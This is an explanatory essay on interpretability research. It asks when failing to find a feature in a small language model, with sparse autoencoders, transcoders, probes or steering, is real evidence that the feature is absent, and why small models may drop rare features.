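# Absent or undetected: when a failed search shows that a small language model lacks a feature

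## What does it mean for a language model to have or lack a feature?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. In language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of this research is a search for features, which are internal patterns that stand for a concept, such as a city, a tone of voice or a word the model is about to write. Researchers often find a feature in a large model and fail to find it in a smaller one. The smaller model may lack the feature, or the search may have missed it, and the results look the same either way.

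Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe such a case in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave five Qwen-3 models prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model needs some information about the noun before it writes the article. In the largest model, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), they found internal units for "accountant" already active at the word "is". Switching such units off made the correct "an" less likely. In the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, they found very few such units active, and both models always chose "a". The small models may choose the wrong article because they never represent the accountant in advance, or because they represent it in a form that the tool could not detect and fail to connect it to the article.

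### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation, which is a point in d-dimensional space. Each layer adds the outputs of two modules to this running list. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. Because layers add to the list, later layers can use what earlier ones computed.

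A feature is a property of the input, or of a planned output, that the model represents in its activations, though researchers use the word differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, require the pattern to predict the concept and also be causally relevant to it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, apply the word to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. A pattern that a researcher can read but the model never uses is therefore a feature only under the second definition, so the two groups could disagree about whether a model "lacks" a feature while looking at the same data.

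According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature is a direction φ in activation space. The strength of the feature in an activation h is then roughly the projection φ · h, and adding more of φ to h should push the model's behaviour toward the concept it represents. The strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all features, looks false. Lee and colleagues list studies in which models place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. The weak version, which covers only some features, is hard to refute because any counterexample can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. A claim that a feature is absent needs to name the same four things.

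A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store many more features than that, by using directions that overlap slightly. The price is interference. If h is a sum of features, h = Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ, with each φᵢ of length one, then reading along φⱼ gives

φⱼ · h = αⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ αᵢ(φᵢ · φⱼ)

The first term is the strength of the wanted feature, and the rest is leakage from other features, which stays small as long as few of them are active at once. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. If it holds, single entries in the activation list will rarely match single concepts, and researchers need tools to separate the features.

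### The tools of the search

The most common such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the rebuilt activation as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here x is the original activation, dᵢ the direction that belongs to latent i, and fᵢ(x) how strongly that latent is on; the function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training picks b, dᵢ, wᵢ and cᵢ to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

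‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. A latent tends to stay off if activating it would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error.

A dictionary's size is the number of latents it has. Latents that never fire are called dead, and the rest are called alive. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent in the largest dictionary fires on mentions of the Golden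 Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues call latents "features", as most papers do, but a latent may not match a feature of the model, and a feature may have no latent. They describe their own set of features as incomplete.

A transcoder has nearly the same form as an autoencoder, but it uses its few active latents to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore describes a step of computation rather than a state. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. Whatever a transcoder fails to predict goes into an error term, and they acknowledge that this term may contain features.

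With probes, the researcher instead starts with a concept and trains a small classifier on labelled activations to predict whether that property is present. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the activations h, ŷ = g(Wh + b), where g turns the sum into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. According to Barez and colleagues, low accuracy suggests either that the information is missing or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it.

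Steering tests what a pattern does by adding a multiple of a chosen vector v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. When Templeton and colleagues turned up the bridge latent, the model wrote about the bridge. Two related methods are ablation, which removes a pattern, and activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a different prompt.

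### Four senses of "present"

These tools do not all test for the same thing. A feature can be present in a model in at least four senses:

- Recoverable: some function, however complicated, can compute the property from the activation.
- Linearly readable: a linear probe can do it.
- Separate: the property has a direction of its own, beyond a blend of the directions of other features.
- Used: changing the pattern changes what the model writes, in the way that the property predicts.

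Recoverability is a very weak criterion for having a feature. After a small model processes the words "handles financial records", its activations hold enough information for a sufficiently complex function to compute "accountant", even if the model never does so itself. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is computable from an activation and one that the activation encodes.

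In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, the colour of a piece was recoverable from the activations but not reliably readable by a linear probe. Lee and colleagues report that Neel Nanda and co-workers trained linear probes to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece, and these reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Ownership and whose turn it is together determine the colour, so the colour can be recovered, but only by combining the two facts in a way that a weighted sum cannot. A researcher who had tested only for black and white might have reported that the model does not keep track of the board.

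Lee and colleagues define readability precisely. A feature is linearly represented at a given layer, on given data, if some weights W and bias b keep the average prediction error below a tolerance ε. The researcher chooses ε, so whether a feature counts as absent depends partly on that choice.

A property can also be readable without being a separate feature. A linear probe for "European city" could score well by adding up directions for Paris, Rome and Madrid in a model that has no direction for European cities as such. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Decodability is Not Causality* when they analysed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. Removing latents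 from both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of latents that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe for truth therefore combined latents that affect the model's answers with latents that have little effect on them.

In the most demanding sense, a model has a feature only if it uses that feature. This sense is the closest to what philosophers mean by representation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A probe checks only whether the state carries the information.

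*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the clearest case of a feature that is present in one sense and absent in another. Each prompt contains the first line of a couplet, for example one ending in "fright", and the model has to write a second line that rhymes. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, linear probes on the activation at the line break could predict the rhyme word about eight tokens before it appeared. Ma and Rui then replaced that activation with the one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples from Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B.

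So Llama-3.1-70B has the coming rhyme at the line break if "has" means linearly readable, but not if it means used. The evidence that the model doesn't use it there is itself a failed search, but a fairly good one, because patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in the same model. That word serves as a positive control, a feature that researchers know is present and look for with the same method to check whether the method can find it. However, the test covered only five pairs of prompts and left the original rhyme word in place, so the information at the line break may still influence the rhyme, but too weakly to override that word. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) finds the same difference between readable and used information in a much simpler network. Probes can read three properties of a string of brackets, including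 how deeply the brackets nest, but the network relies on only one, the bracket most recently left open.

"The small model has no accountant feature" could mean that no latent fired, that a probe failed, or that steering did nothing. Any one of these can be true without the others, so an absence claim is hard to evaluate unless we know which one is meant.

### Missing or missed

Once the sense is fixed, a search can end in four ways:

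| | The model has the feature | The model lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds it | Correct discovery | False discovery |
| The search does not find it | Missed feature (false null) | True absence |

A null result is any outcome in the bottom row. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the chance that the method finds a feature that is present, so it applies to the left-hand column. Without an estimate of this rate, we can't tell how much weight to give a null result. The two small Qwen-3 models are in the bottom row, and counting active latents does not determine which column they belong in. Some features are truly absent, since small models fail to learn some rare or complex tasks at all. But Barez and colleagues warn against inferring absence from a comparison of two models, because when a tool finds a feature in only one of them, the other may still have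 representations that could steer it toward the same behaviour.

Four limits of a search can produce a false null:

- Dictionary size. An autoencoder with too few latents has to leave features out, and Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries.
- Sparsity. The penalty on activity can keep a latent off, or fold its feature into another latent, although the model represents the concept.
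- Coverage. The search sees only the texts, layers and token positions on which the researchers ran it.
- Probe power. A probe may be too simple, or have too few examples, to pick up a signal that is there.

These limits affect some studies more than others. The Qwen-3 transcoders had 163,840 latents per layer in every model, so if the search missed a feature in the small models, coverage is a more likely reason than dictionary size. Hanna and Ameisen counted a latent only if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either pushed the model toward the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten strongest example texts. A small model could have a vaguer feature, such as one for office jobs in general, that fails this rule but still represents something about the upcoming noun.

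"Small" has no fixed meaning in this research. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They call a model small relative to a larger one if, even with unlimited training data, its prediction error would stay clearly above the error that the larger one reaches on a limited budget. Hanna and Ameisen's models range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while Ma and Rui's go up to 70 billion. A family of several sizes is more useful than a single pair because it allows a dose-response check, which tests whether the measured strength of a feature changes in an orderly way with model size or with how often the concept occurs in training.

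## Why does a failed search prove less than a successful one?

Hanna and Ameisen needed only a few latents to show that the largest Qwen-3 model represents "accountant" before it writes the article "an". These latents were active at the right word, and switching them off changed the output. They would have had to rule out every place where such a representation could be, and every form it could take, to show that the smallest model has none. A model with 30 layers has 300 activations for a ten-token prompt. The concept could lie along any direction in any of them, or in a shape that no single direction captures, such as the circle that represents the days of the week.

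### One instance against every possibility

A model has a feature if the feature exists in at least one combination of layer, position and encoding, so one good instance is enough to show that the model has it. Showing that the model lacks the feature requires searching every combination without finding it.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of this for probes. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model's internal representations of those inputs must differ, because the probe's output depends only on the representation. If the outputs are equal, the representations may be identical, or they may differ in a way that the probe discards. A probe can therefore show that a model does not separate two inputs only if the probe never gives the same output for two different representations that the model can produce. Linear probes fall far short of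 this condition. A linear probe's output, w · h + b, stays the same whenever the activation h moves at right angles to the weights w, so a probe on an activation of 4,000 numbers is unaffected by movement in 3,999 dimensions.

The theorem assumes that a model either separates two inputs or does not, and any difference counts, however small. Mahran leaves open how far the results extend to graded cases, such as features in superposition, which a model separates only up to interference. The assumption also means that having a feature, in the theorem's sense, is little more than the feature being recoverable. A system that can copy its input separates all inputs, regardless of what it understands. Language models lack almost no features in this weak sense, which is rarely the sense researchers have in mind when they claim that a model lacks one.

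Researchers want to make narrower claims, some of which are much easier to support. One example is "No linear probe on layer 12, at the last word, can tell these accountant prompts from those baker prompts," which concerns one activation and one way of reading it. Training a linear probe searches all directions at once, so if a probe trained on enough data fails, nearly every possibility the claim covers has been checked. But as Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability*, a negative probe result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher extracted the activations.

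Behavioural tests have the same limit. Mahran shows that a model's answers can establish that it draws a distinction, but can establish that it doesn't draw one only if the model cooperates, meaning that it passes every test it can pass using the distinctions it draws. The small Qwen-3 models always write "a", which is evidence against an accountant feature only to the extent that they would write "an" if they had one.

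### How much a null result is worth

Scientists often say that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Taken literally, this is false. Let D be the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate (the chance that the method reports a feature the model lacks), and π the probability of presence before the search. Bayes' rule then gives

P(present | null) = π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

P(present | positive) = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

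The first expression is smaller than π exactly when D is greater than F. A null is therefore evidence of absence whenever the method finds present features more often than it raises false alarms. How strong the evidence is depends mostly on D. With π = 0.5 and F = 0.05, the results are:

| Detection rate | Chance that the feature is present after a null | Chance that it is present after a positive result |
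|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At a detection rate of 0.08, a null result is almost no evidence of absence, because the search would usually find nothing even if the feature were present. A positive result is also weak evidence at that rate. At 0.60, a positive result multiplies the odds that the feature is present by 12, while a null result divides them by only 2.4. At 0.95, the two results are equally informative.

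How much a failed search proves also depends on how likely the feature seemed beforehand. Someone who was 90% sure that the small model had the feature would still be 79% sure after a failed search with a method that detects the feature 60% of the time when it is present.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued against the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Strevens (2008) sets out the argument in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober. If finding something would support a hypothesis, then failing to find it must count against the hypothesis to some degree, because a hypothesis that makes finding it more likely also makes failing to find it less likely. Sober concludes that the slogan must mean that absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence.

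A failed search can provide no evidence at all, as a fishing example that Sober takes from the physicist Arthur Eddington shows. Every fish in a net is more than ten inches long. If the holes in the net let every shorter fish escape, this catch doesn't favour the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are that long over the hypothesis that only half are, because the net would hold only long fish either way. The detection rate for short fish is zero, and so is the false-alarm rate, so the absence of short fish from the net is no evidence about the lake. Similarly, if a dictionary has no latent for rare professions, searching it for that feature will fail whether or not the model has it.

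Strevens instead reads the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is evidence, but not objective evidence, because scientists disagree about how strong it is. The example is a hunt for the fossil of an intermediate form between two species. If the form never existed, no expedition will find its fossil. If it did exist, the chance of missing it depends on where it lived, how its remains decayed and where the expedition dug, and each scientist will weigh these differently. Finding the fossil settles the question for everyone, because the detection rate no longer matters when the false-alarm rate is zero. After an empty dig, one scientist can conclude that the form never existed and another that nobody has looked hard enough.

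The argument also applies when the feature is only evidence of something larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that plans ahead has an accountant feature with probability 0.9, and a model that does not plan has one with probability 0.3. If the search has detection rate D and no false alarms, finding the feature multiplies the odds that the model plans by 0.9D / 0.3D = 3, because D cancels. Failing to find it divides those odds by (1 − 0.3D) / (1 − 0.9D), which does depend on D and is 1.05 when D is 0.08 and 4.9 when D is 0.95.

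This view implies that a failed search gives no objective evidence of absence unless it covers everything. Strevens calls this "rather extreme" and offers it as an interpretation of the slogan, without defending it. It seems too extreme for language models. Fossilization takes too long for anyone to bury known animals and test how often an expedition finds them, but a researcher can take features known to be present in a model and count how often a method finds them. This measures the detection rate objectively, at least for features that resemble the known ones. For sparse autoencoders, the rate depends heavily on the size of the dictionary.

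In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the probabilistic approach for another reason. Researchers who study the distant past often argue from missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer thinks they are right to do so, because the argument gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. In the Qwen-3 case, one such hypothesis is that the transcoders work as well on the small models as on the large one. Brewer's argument is a good reason to follow up a null result, but it doesn't make that result stronger evidence that the feature is absent.

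### Many failed searches

Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult may succeed where a child gets stuck. One probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Yetman recommends trying many probes of different sizes and designs, and holds that if all of them fail, this is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" of absence. Probes often detect anything that correlates with the property, so if they all fail, that is evidence that the correlates are absent too.

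If searches fail independently, five searches with a detection rate of 0.60 would all miss a present feature only about 1% of the time. Five failed searches would therefore lower the probability that the feature is present from 0.50 to about 0.01. With a detection rate of 0.08, they would lower it only to about 0.40.

When several probes cannot detect the same encodings, they fail together, and each failure after the first adds almost no evidence. According to Mahran, another observer helps if and only if it distinguishes some pair of inputs that none of the existing observers distinguish. In the Othello model, ten more linear probes for black and white pieces would have done no better than the first. A probe for "my piece" and "your piece" succeeded because it tested a different encoding. A study that varies only the random seed has in effect run one search, so a set of failed probes is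 stronger evidence if the probes differ in what they could have found.

### Successful searches can mislead too

So far the assumed false-alarm rate has been low, at 0.05. If it is higher, positive results lose their advantage over negative ones, and there are at least three ways a search can seem to find a feature that isn't there in the relevant sense.

A successful probe may have found a different property from the one it was meant to find. In an experiment that Yetman discusses, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on activations from the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model to tell true statements from false ones. The probes reached accuracies between 72% and 97%, but accuracy dropped sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.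 Yetman rightly replies that such a probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, if only indirectly, but this doesn't establish that the model has a feature for truth.

Braun shows how high the false-alarm rate can be. The study used linear probes to try to detect whether a model had seen a set of benchmark questions during training. A probe trained to separate two sets of questions will use any difference between them, including topic and style, so the analysis has to subtract what such surface differences explain. In simulations with no real effect, one natural way of scoring the probes had a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.03 to 0.99, depending on the size of the control set the analyst chose. A better procedure fixed this in simulation. On real models, it produced one apparently significant result, with p = 0.0075, but this rose to p = 0.0745 once Braun accounted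 for the uncertainty in the correction.

A second possibility is that the information is there but the model doesn't use it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes reached high accuracy on properties that the model did not need for its task. The truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct also relied partly on latents that the model did not use. When Tiwari and colleagues removed those latents, the probe's reading shifted by 24%. Removing the latents that the probe shared with the model shifted the reading by only 5% but changed far more answers, so the size of the probe's response was a poor guide to the size of the effect on behaviour.

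Amnesic probing tests for this problem. The researcher removes the information that a probe reads from the activation, lets the model continue, and measures how much its performance drops. According to Barez and colleagues, the method assumes that a probe can decode the property and that the removal takes out only that property. It can therefore expose a false discovery, but it can't find a missed feature, because the researcher needs a successful probe to know what to remove.

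Probing can also err in both directions within one network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers, which divide an image into regions and process each as a token, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A study using only probes would have placed the computation that determines the answer in the wrong layers. Patching is also ambiguous, since it shows that a token matters but not whether it carries the count or some intermediate signal.

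The third possibility is that the model never learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and 32 latents were active on each token. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each latent from texts that activated it, then used the explanation to judge which highlighted words in other examples activated it.

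In many settings the explanations scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. In a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of every token, and scores fell to near chance. So the method can produce low scores, but it often doesn't for a network that has learned nothing.

One possible cause is structure in the text. Most words are absent from most sentences, so a model's input is already roughly a sparse sum of directions, x = Az, where z has few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WA)z, which changes the directions but leaves the sparse z unchanged, so an autoencoder can still recover it. Heap and colleagues find some evidence that random networks also make their inputs sparser, but do not determine which effect matters more.

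However, the latents in the random models tend to fire on one or a few specific words, such as "trainers" or "papers", while those in the trained models fire on a wider range of words in later layers. Some of the trained models' latents fire on many different words that still fit a single explanation. A latent for "papers" in a random network correctly shows that the activations carry the word's identity, but it is a false alarm if taken as evidence that the model has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average explanation scores fail to show that autoencoders find anything extra in trained models, not that they find nothing extra.

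In their results, scores also rose with model size in every version except the noise control, and the gap between trained and random models was wider at 70 million parameters than at 6.9 billion. A researcher who counts interpretable latents could therefore find more of them in a larger model than in a smaller one, even if both models have learned the same things.

### When the asymmetry disappears

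The size of the asymmetry depends on the search's detection rate, D, and its false-alarm rate, F. A positive result multiplies the odds that the feature is present by D/F, and a null divides them by (1 − F)/(1 − D). When F is below one half, a positive result is more informative than a null only if D lies between F and 1 − F. If F is 0.05 and D is 0.99, for example, the null is the stronger evidence. An F of 0.50 is not far-fetched if "success" means finding a latent with a plausible explanation. With that F and a D of 0.60, a prior probability of 0.50 becomes 0.55 after a positive result and 0.44 after a null, so neither result is worth reporting on its own.

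Researchers also influence these rates through the rule by which they declare success. Take tests that each have a detection rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and suppose that their errors are independent:

| Rule for declaring the feature present | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of presence after a positive result | Chance of presence after a null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test succeeds | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
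| At least one of five tests succeeds | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Both of two tests succeed | 0.36 | 0.0025 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

A strict rule for deciding that a feature has been found makes a discovery more credible but a failed search weaker evidence of absence, and a lenient rule does the reverse. Careful interpretability researchers usually use a strict rule because they want to convince readers that a feature exists. Hanna and Ameisen also used a strict rule for counting latents, which makes the accountant feature in the 14-billion-parameter model more credible but raises the chance of missing a weak version of it in the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

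## Why would a small model truly lack a feature that a larger one has?

Before anyone searches for a feature, how likely a small model is to have it depends on the model's training. A language model learns by predicting text, and each training step adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. Training favours a feature only if it lowers the loss more than another use of the same parameters and dimensions would. A small model has fewer of both, so it has to leave out more features.

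### Dropped, shared or given its own dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this choice in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n artificial features, most of which are zero. The network compresses x into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of W is the direction for feature i. If training shrinks that column to zero, the network lacks the feature. The loss weights each feature's error by an importance that the researchers choose.

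Training gave some features their own dimension, stored others in superposition and dropped the rest. When a network with two dimensions was trained on five features that were always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

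The trade-off is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, and that its value is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I, which is at most 1. Dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4), its importance times its variance. Storing the two in opposite directions costs nothing unless both are active at once, which adds an average loss of p²(1 + I)/6. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

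p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

If the two features are equally important, sharing helps as long as each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, the limit falls to 16%.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of normal length and one with directions of almost zero length, though nothing distinguished them beforehand. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. This width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. For these features the formula gives about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Dropping a feature adds the same error at any width, but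 keeping it causes less interference as the network gets wider, so at some width keeping it becomes the better choice. When some features were more frequent than others, the networks represented the rarest ones last.

### Room alone may not be the limit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a layer with on the order of k² log m neurons can store m features as directions, with at most k active at once, so that a linear probe can read each feature to within an error ε. It also proves that nearly that many neurons are necessary. The construction picks m random directions such that any two overlap by less than ε/k, which keeps the total interference from k active features below ε. The number of such nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the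 neurons required. Doubling the number of features active at once quadruples the neurons required.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that small models don't simply run out of directions. With k = 10 and ε = 0.5, the construction needs about 22,000 neurons for a million features, while the 4-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues trained has only 4,096 dimensions. But the guarantee covers even the worst combination of active features, and a model that tolerates occasional errors could manage with far fewer neurons. The theorem also shows only that suitable directions exist, not that training finds them. A model also has to use its features as well as store them, and Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d₂ neurons contains only d₂ linear probes, far fewer than the features it could in principle read.

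A narrow model is unlikely to lose broad topics first. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained narrower networks to imitate Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. They then trained linear probes for six properties of a text, such as whether it is French, legal or about sports. In a network with 128 dimensions, each probe's accuracy was within three percentage points of its accuracy in Pythia-410M. If a study reports that a small model lacks a feature as coarse as "legal text", a faulty search is a more likely explanation than a missing feature.

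### Features compete by utility

To find out which features a network fails to represent, Huang and colleagues used one that learns many tasks at once. Task k makes up a share πₖ of the training examples, and its answers depend on several features with strengths λₖ₁, λₖ₂ and so on. All the features are at right angles to each other. The network compresses each input into N numbers, and a linear decoder for each task predicts the answer from them.

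If the network keeps a feature, the decoder can reproduce that feature's contribution exactly. If it drops feature j of task k, it makes an error of size λₖⱼ whenever task k comes up, which costs πₖλₖⱼ on average. The total loss is the sum of these costs over all dropped features, so the best network of width N keeps the N features with the largest utility:

uₖⱼ = πₖ λₖⱼ

A feature can have low utility because its task is rare, or because the task is complex and spreads its signal over many weak features. Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks, and the losses closely followed the ranking of features by utility. When the tasks also differed in complexity, frequency alone didn't determine the order in which the networks learned features. They learned one feature of the rarest, most complex task before the weaker features of more common tasks.

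This network has no ReLU, so it cannot use superposition and keeps at most N features. The linear version of the network that Elhage and colleagues studied has the same limit. Language models probably do use superposition, so the widths in the next example do not apply to them, although the ranking by utility is more likely to apply.

### The critical width for a rare feature

Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the utilities of the common tasks' features, and suppose that a network of width N already holds the top N. Now turn the direction of the weakest one by an angle θ toward a rare feature with utility uᵣ. The network gives up a fraction sin²θ of the weak common feature and gains the same fraction of the rare one, so the loss changes by

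(μ_N − uᵣ) sin²θ

If μ_N > uᵣ, further training undoes the turn and the rare feature disappears again. If μ_N < uᵣ, the rare feature takes over, so the critical width is the smallest N for which μ_N ≤ uᵣ.

Suppose that the Nth common feature has utility 1/N², and that the rare task makes up 0.25% of the examples and has one feature of strength 1. The rare feature's utility is then 0.0025, or 1/400. At width 19 the weakest common feature has a higher utility, 1/361, so the network learns it instead of the rare feature. At width 20 the two are equal, and any wider network learns the rare feature. If the rare task appears half as often, its feature's utility falls to 1/800, and the network must have a width of at least 29 to learn it, since 28² is 784 and 29² is 841. Making the task 100 times rarer than it was originally multiplies the required width by ten, or by 100 if the common utilities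 fall as 1/N.

### Learning and forgetting in a loop

A narrow network does learn something each time it sees the rare task, but it forgets this before the next time. Huang and colleagues show how with a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron's direction makes an angle θ with the common task's feature, and the rare task's feature lies at 90 degrees. A training step on the common task reduces θ by about η sin 2θ, where η is the learning rate, and a step on the rare task increases it by the same amount. When θ is small, G common steps in a row shrink it to

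θ_G ≈ e^(−2ηG) θ₀

With a learning rate of 0.01, about 13% of what the neuron learned about the rare task remains after 100 common steps, and less than 0.01% remains after 500.

A wider network escapes the loop because common tasks change it less. The gradient from these tasks, meaning the change their examples make to the parameters, depends only on the part of their signal that the network does not yet capture. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient's size is at most 2√(μ₁δ), where δ is the total utility of the common features still missing. If the Nth feature has utility 1/N², increasing the network's width from 20 to 200 cuts δ from about 0.049 to 0.005, and the bound from 0.44 to 0.14.

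In one experiment, researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented all the missed examples in one batch, keeping the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained part of it and built on it. A small model can therefore lack a feature that a larger one has, even when both have seen the same number of examples of the concept, because it forgets what it learned from earlier examples before the next ones arrive.

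### A test in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models on ordinary text with two invented tasks mixed in. The models have nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, although the smallest has 7 million. The researchers gave each of 100 random tokens a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that the number for "address" is smaller than the number for "analyze". In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

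Each task has 10,000 possible examples, and the models trained on half of them. A task's share of the training data ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest share, one example appeared every ten batches, or about 5,000 in a run of 50,000 batches. Because the numbers are secret and random, ordinary text contains no information about them. A model that answers correctly on the other half of the examples must have learned the numbers from the task itself.

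Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and they also solved examples they had not trained on. On modular addition, only larger models at higher frequencies went from memorising examples to solving new ones, which researchers call grokking. Spacing also mattered, as models that saw 100 comparison examples every 100 batches ended with a higher loss on the task than models that saw one in every batch.

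To see whether the features were missing, Huang and colleagues first located them, for comparison, in models that had clearly learned the task. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a part of the activation that plays the role of a given variable, in this case the secret number of an input token. The method copies that part from one example into another and adjusts the choice of part until the answer changes as it would if the number had changed. The search found a single direction in the first layer for which the swap worked 96% of the time. They then measured how well a linear regression on the 50 directions of greatest variance could recover the order of the tokens in every model.

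For modular addition, Huang and colleagues replaced this search with a count based on earlier work, which had found that networks that solve the task represent numbers as positions on circles, each with its own frequency. They averaged the activations for each correct answer from 0 to 99 and counted the frequencies that explained more than about 4% of the variance, twice the share each would explain if the variance were spread evenly. They then added up these counts over all layers.

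On both measures, larger models and models that had seen the task more often had more of the task's features. Models with more of these features also did better on new examples. But both measures can miss features, because they detect only the form that features take in successful models. A small model that stored the order of the tokens along a curve, or outside the top 50 directions, would score low. Using only 50 directions probably favours small models, because the smallest has only 64 dimensions. The circle count, however, favours larger models because it is summed over layers. The smallest model has 8 layers and the others have 16, so the smallest would score about half as much even if each of its layers were just as good.

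Test accuracy is an independent check on both measures. A model that scores at chance on new pairs is not using the order of the tokens, whatever its activations contain. The evidence is therefore strongest that the model does not use the feature, and weaker that the feature cannot be read linearly from its activations.

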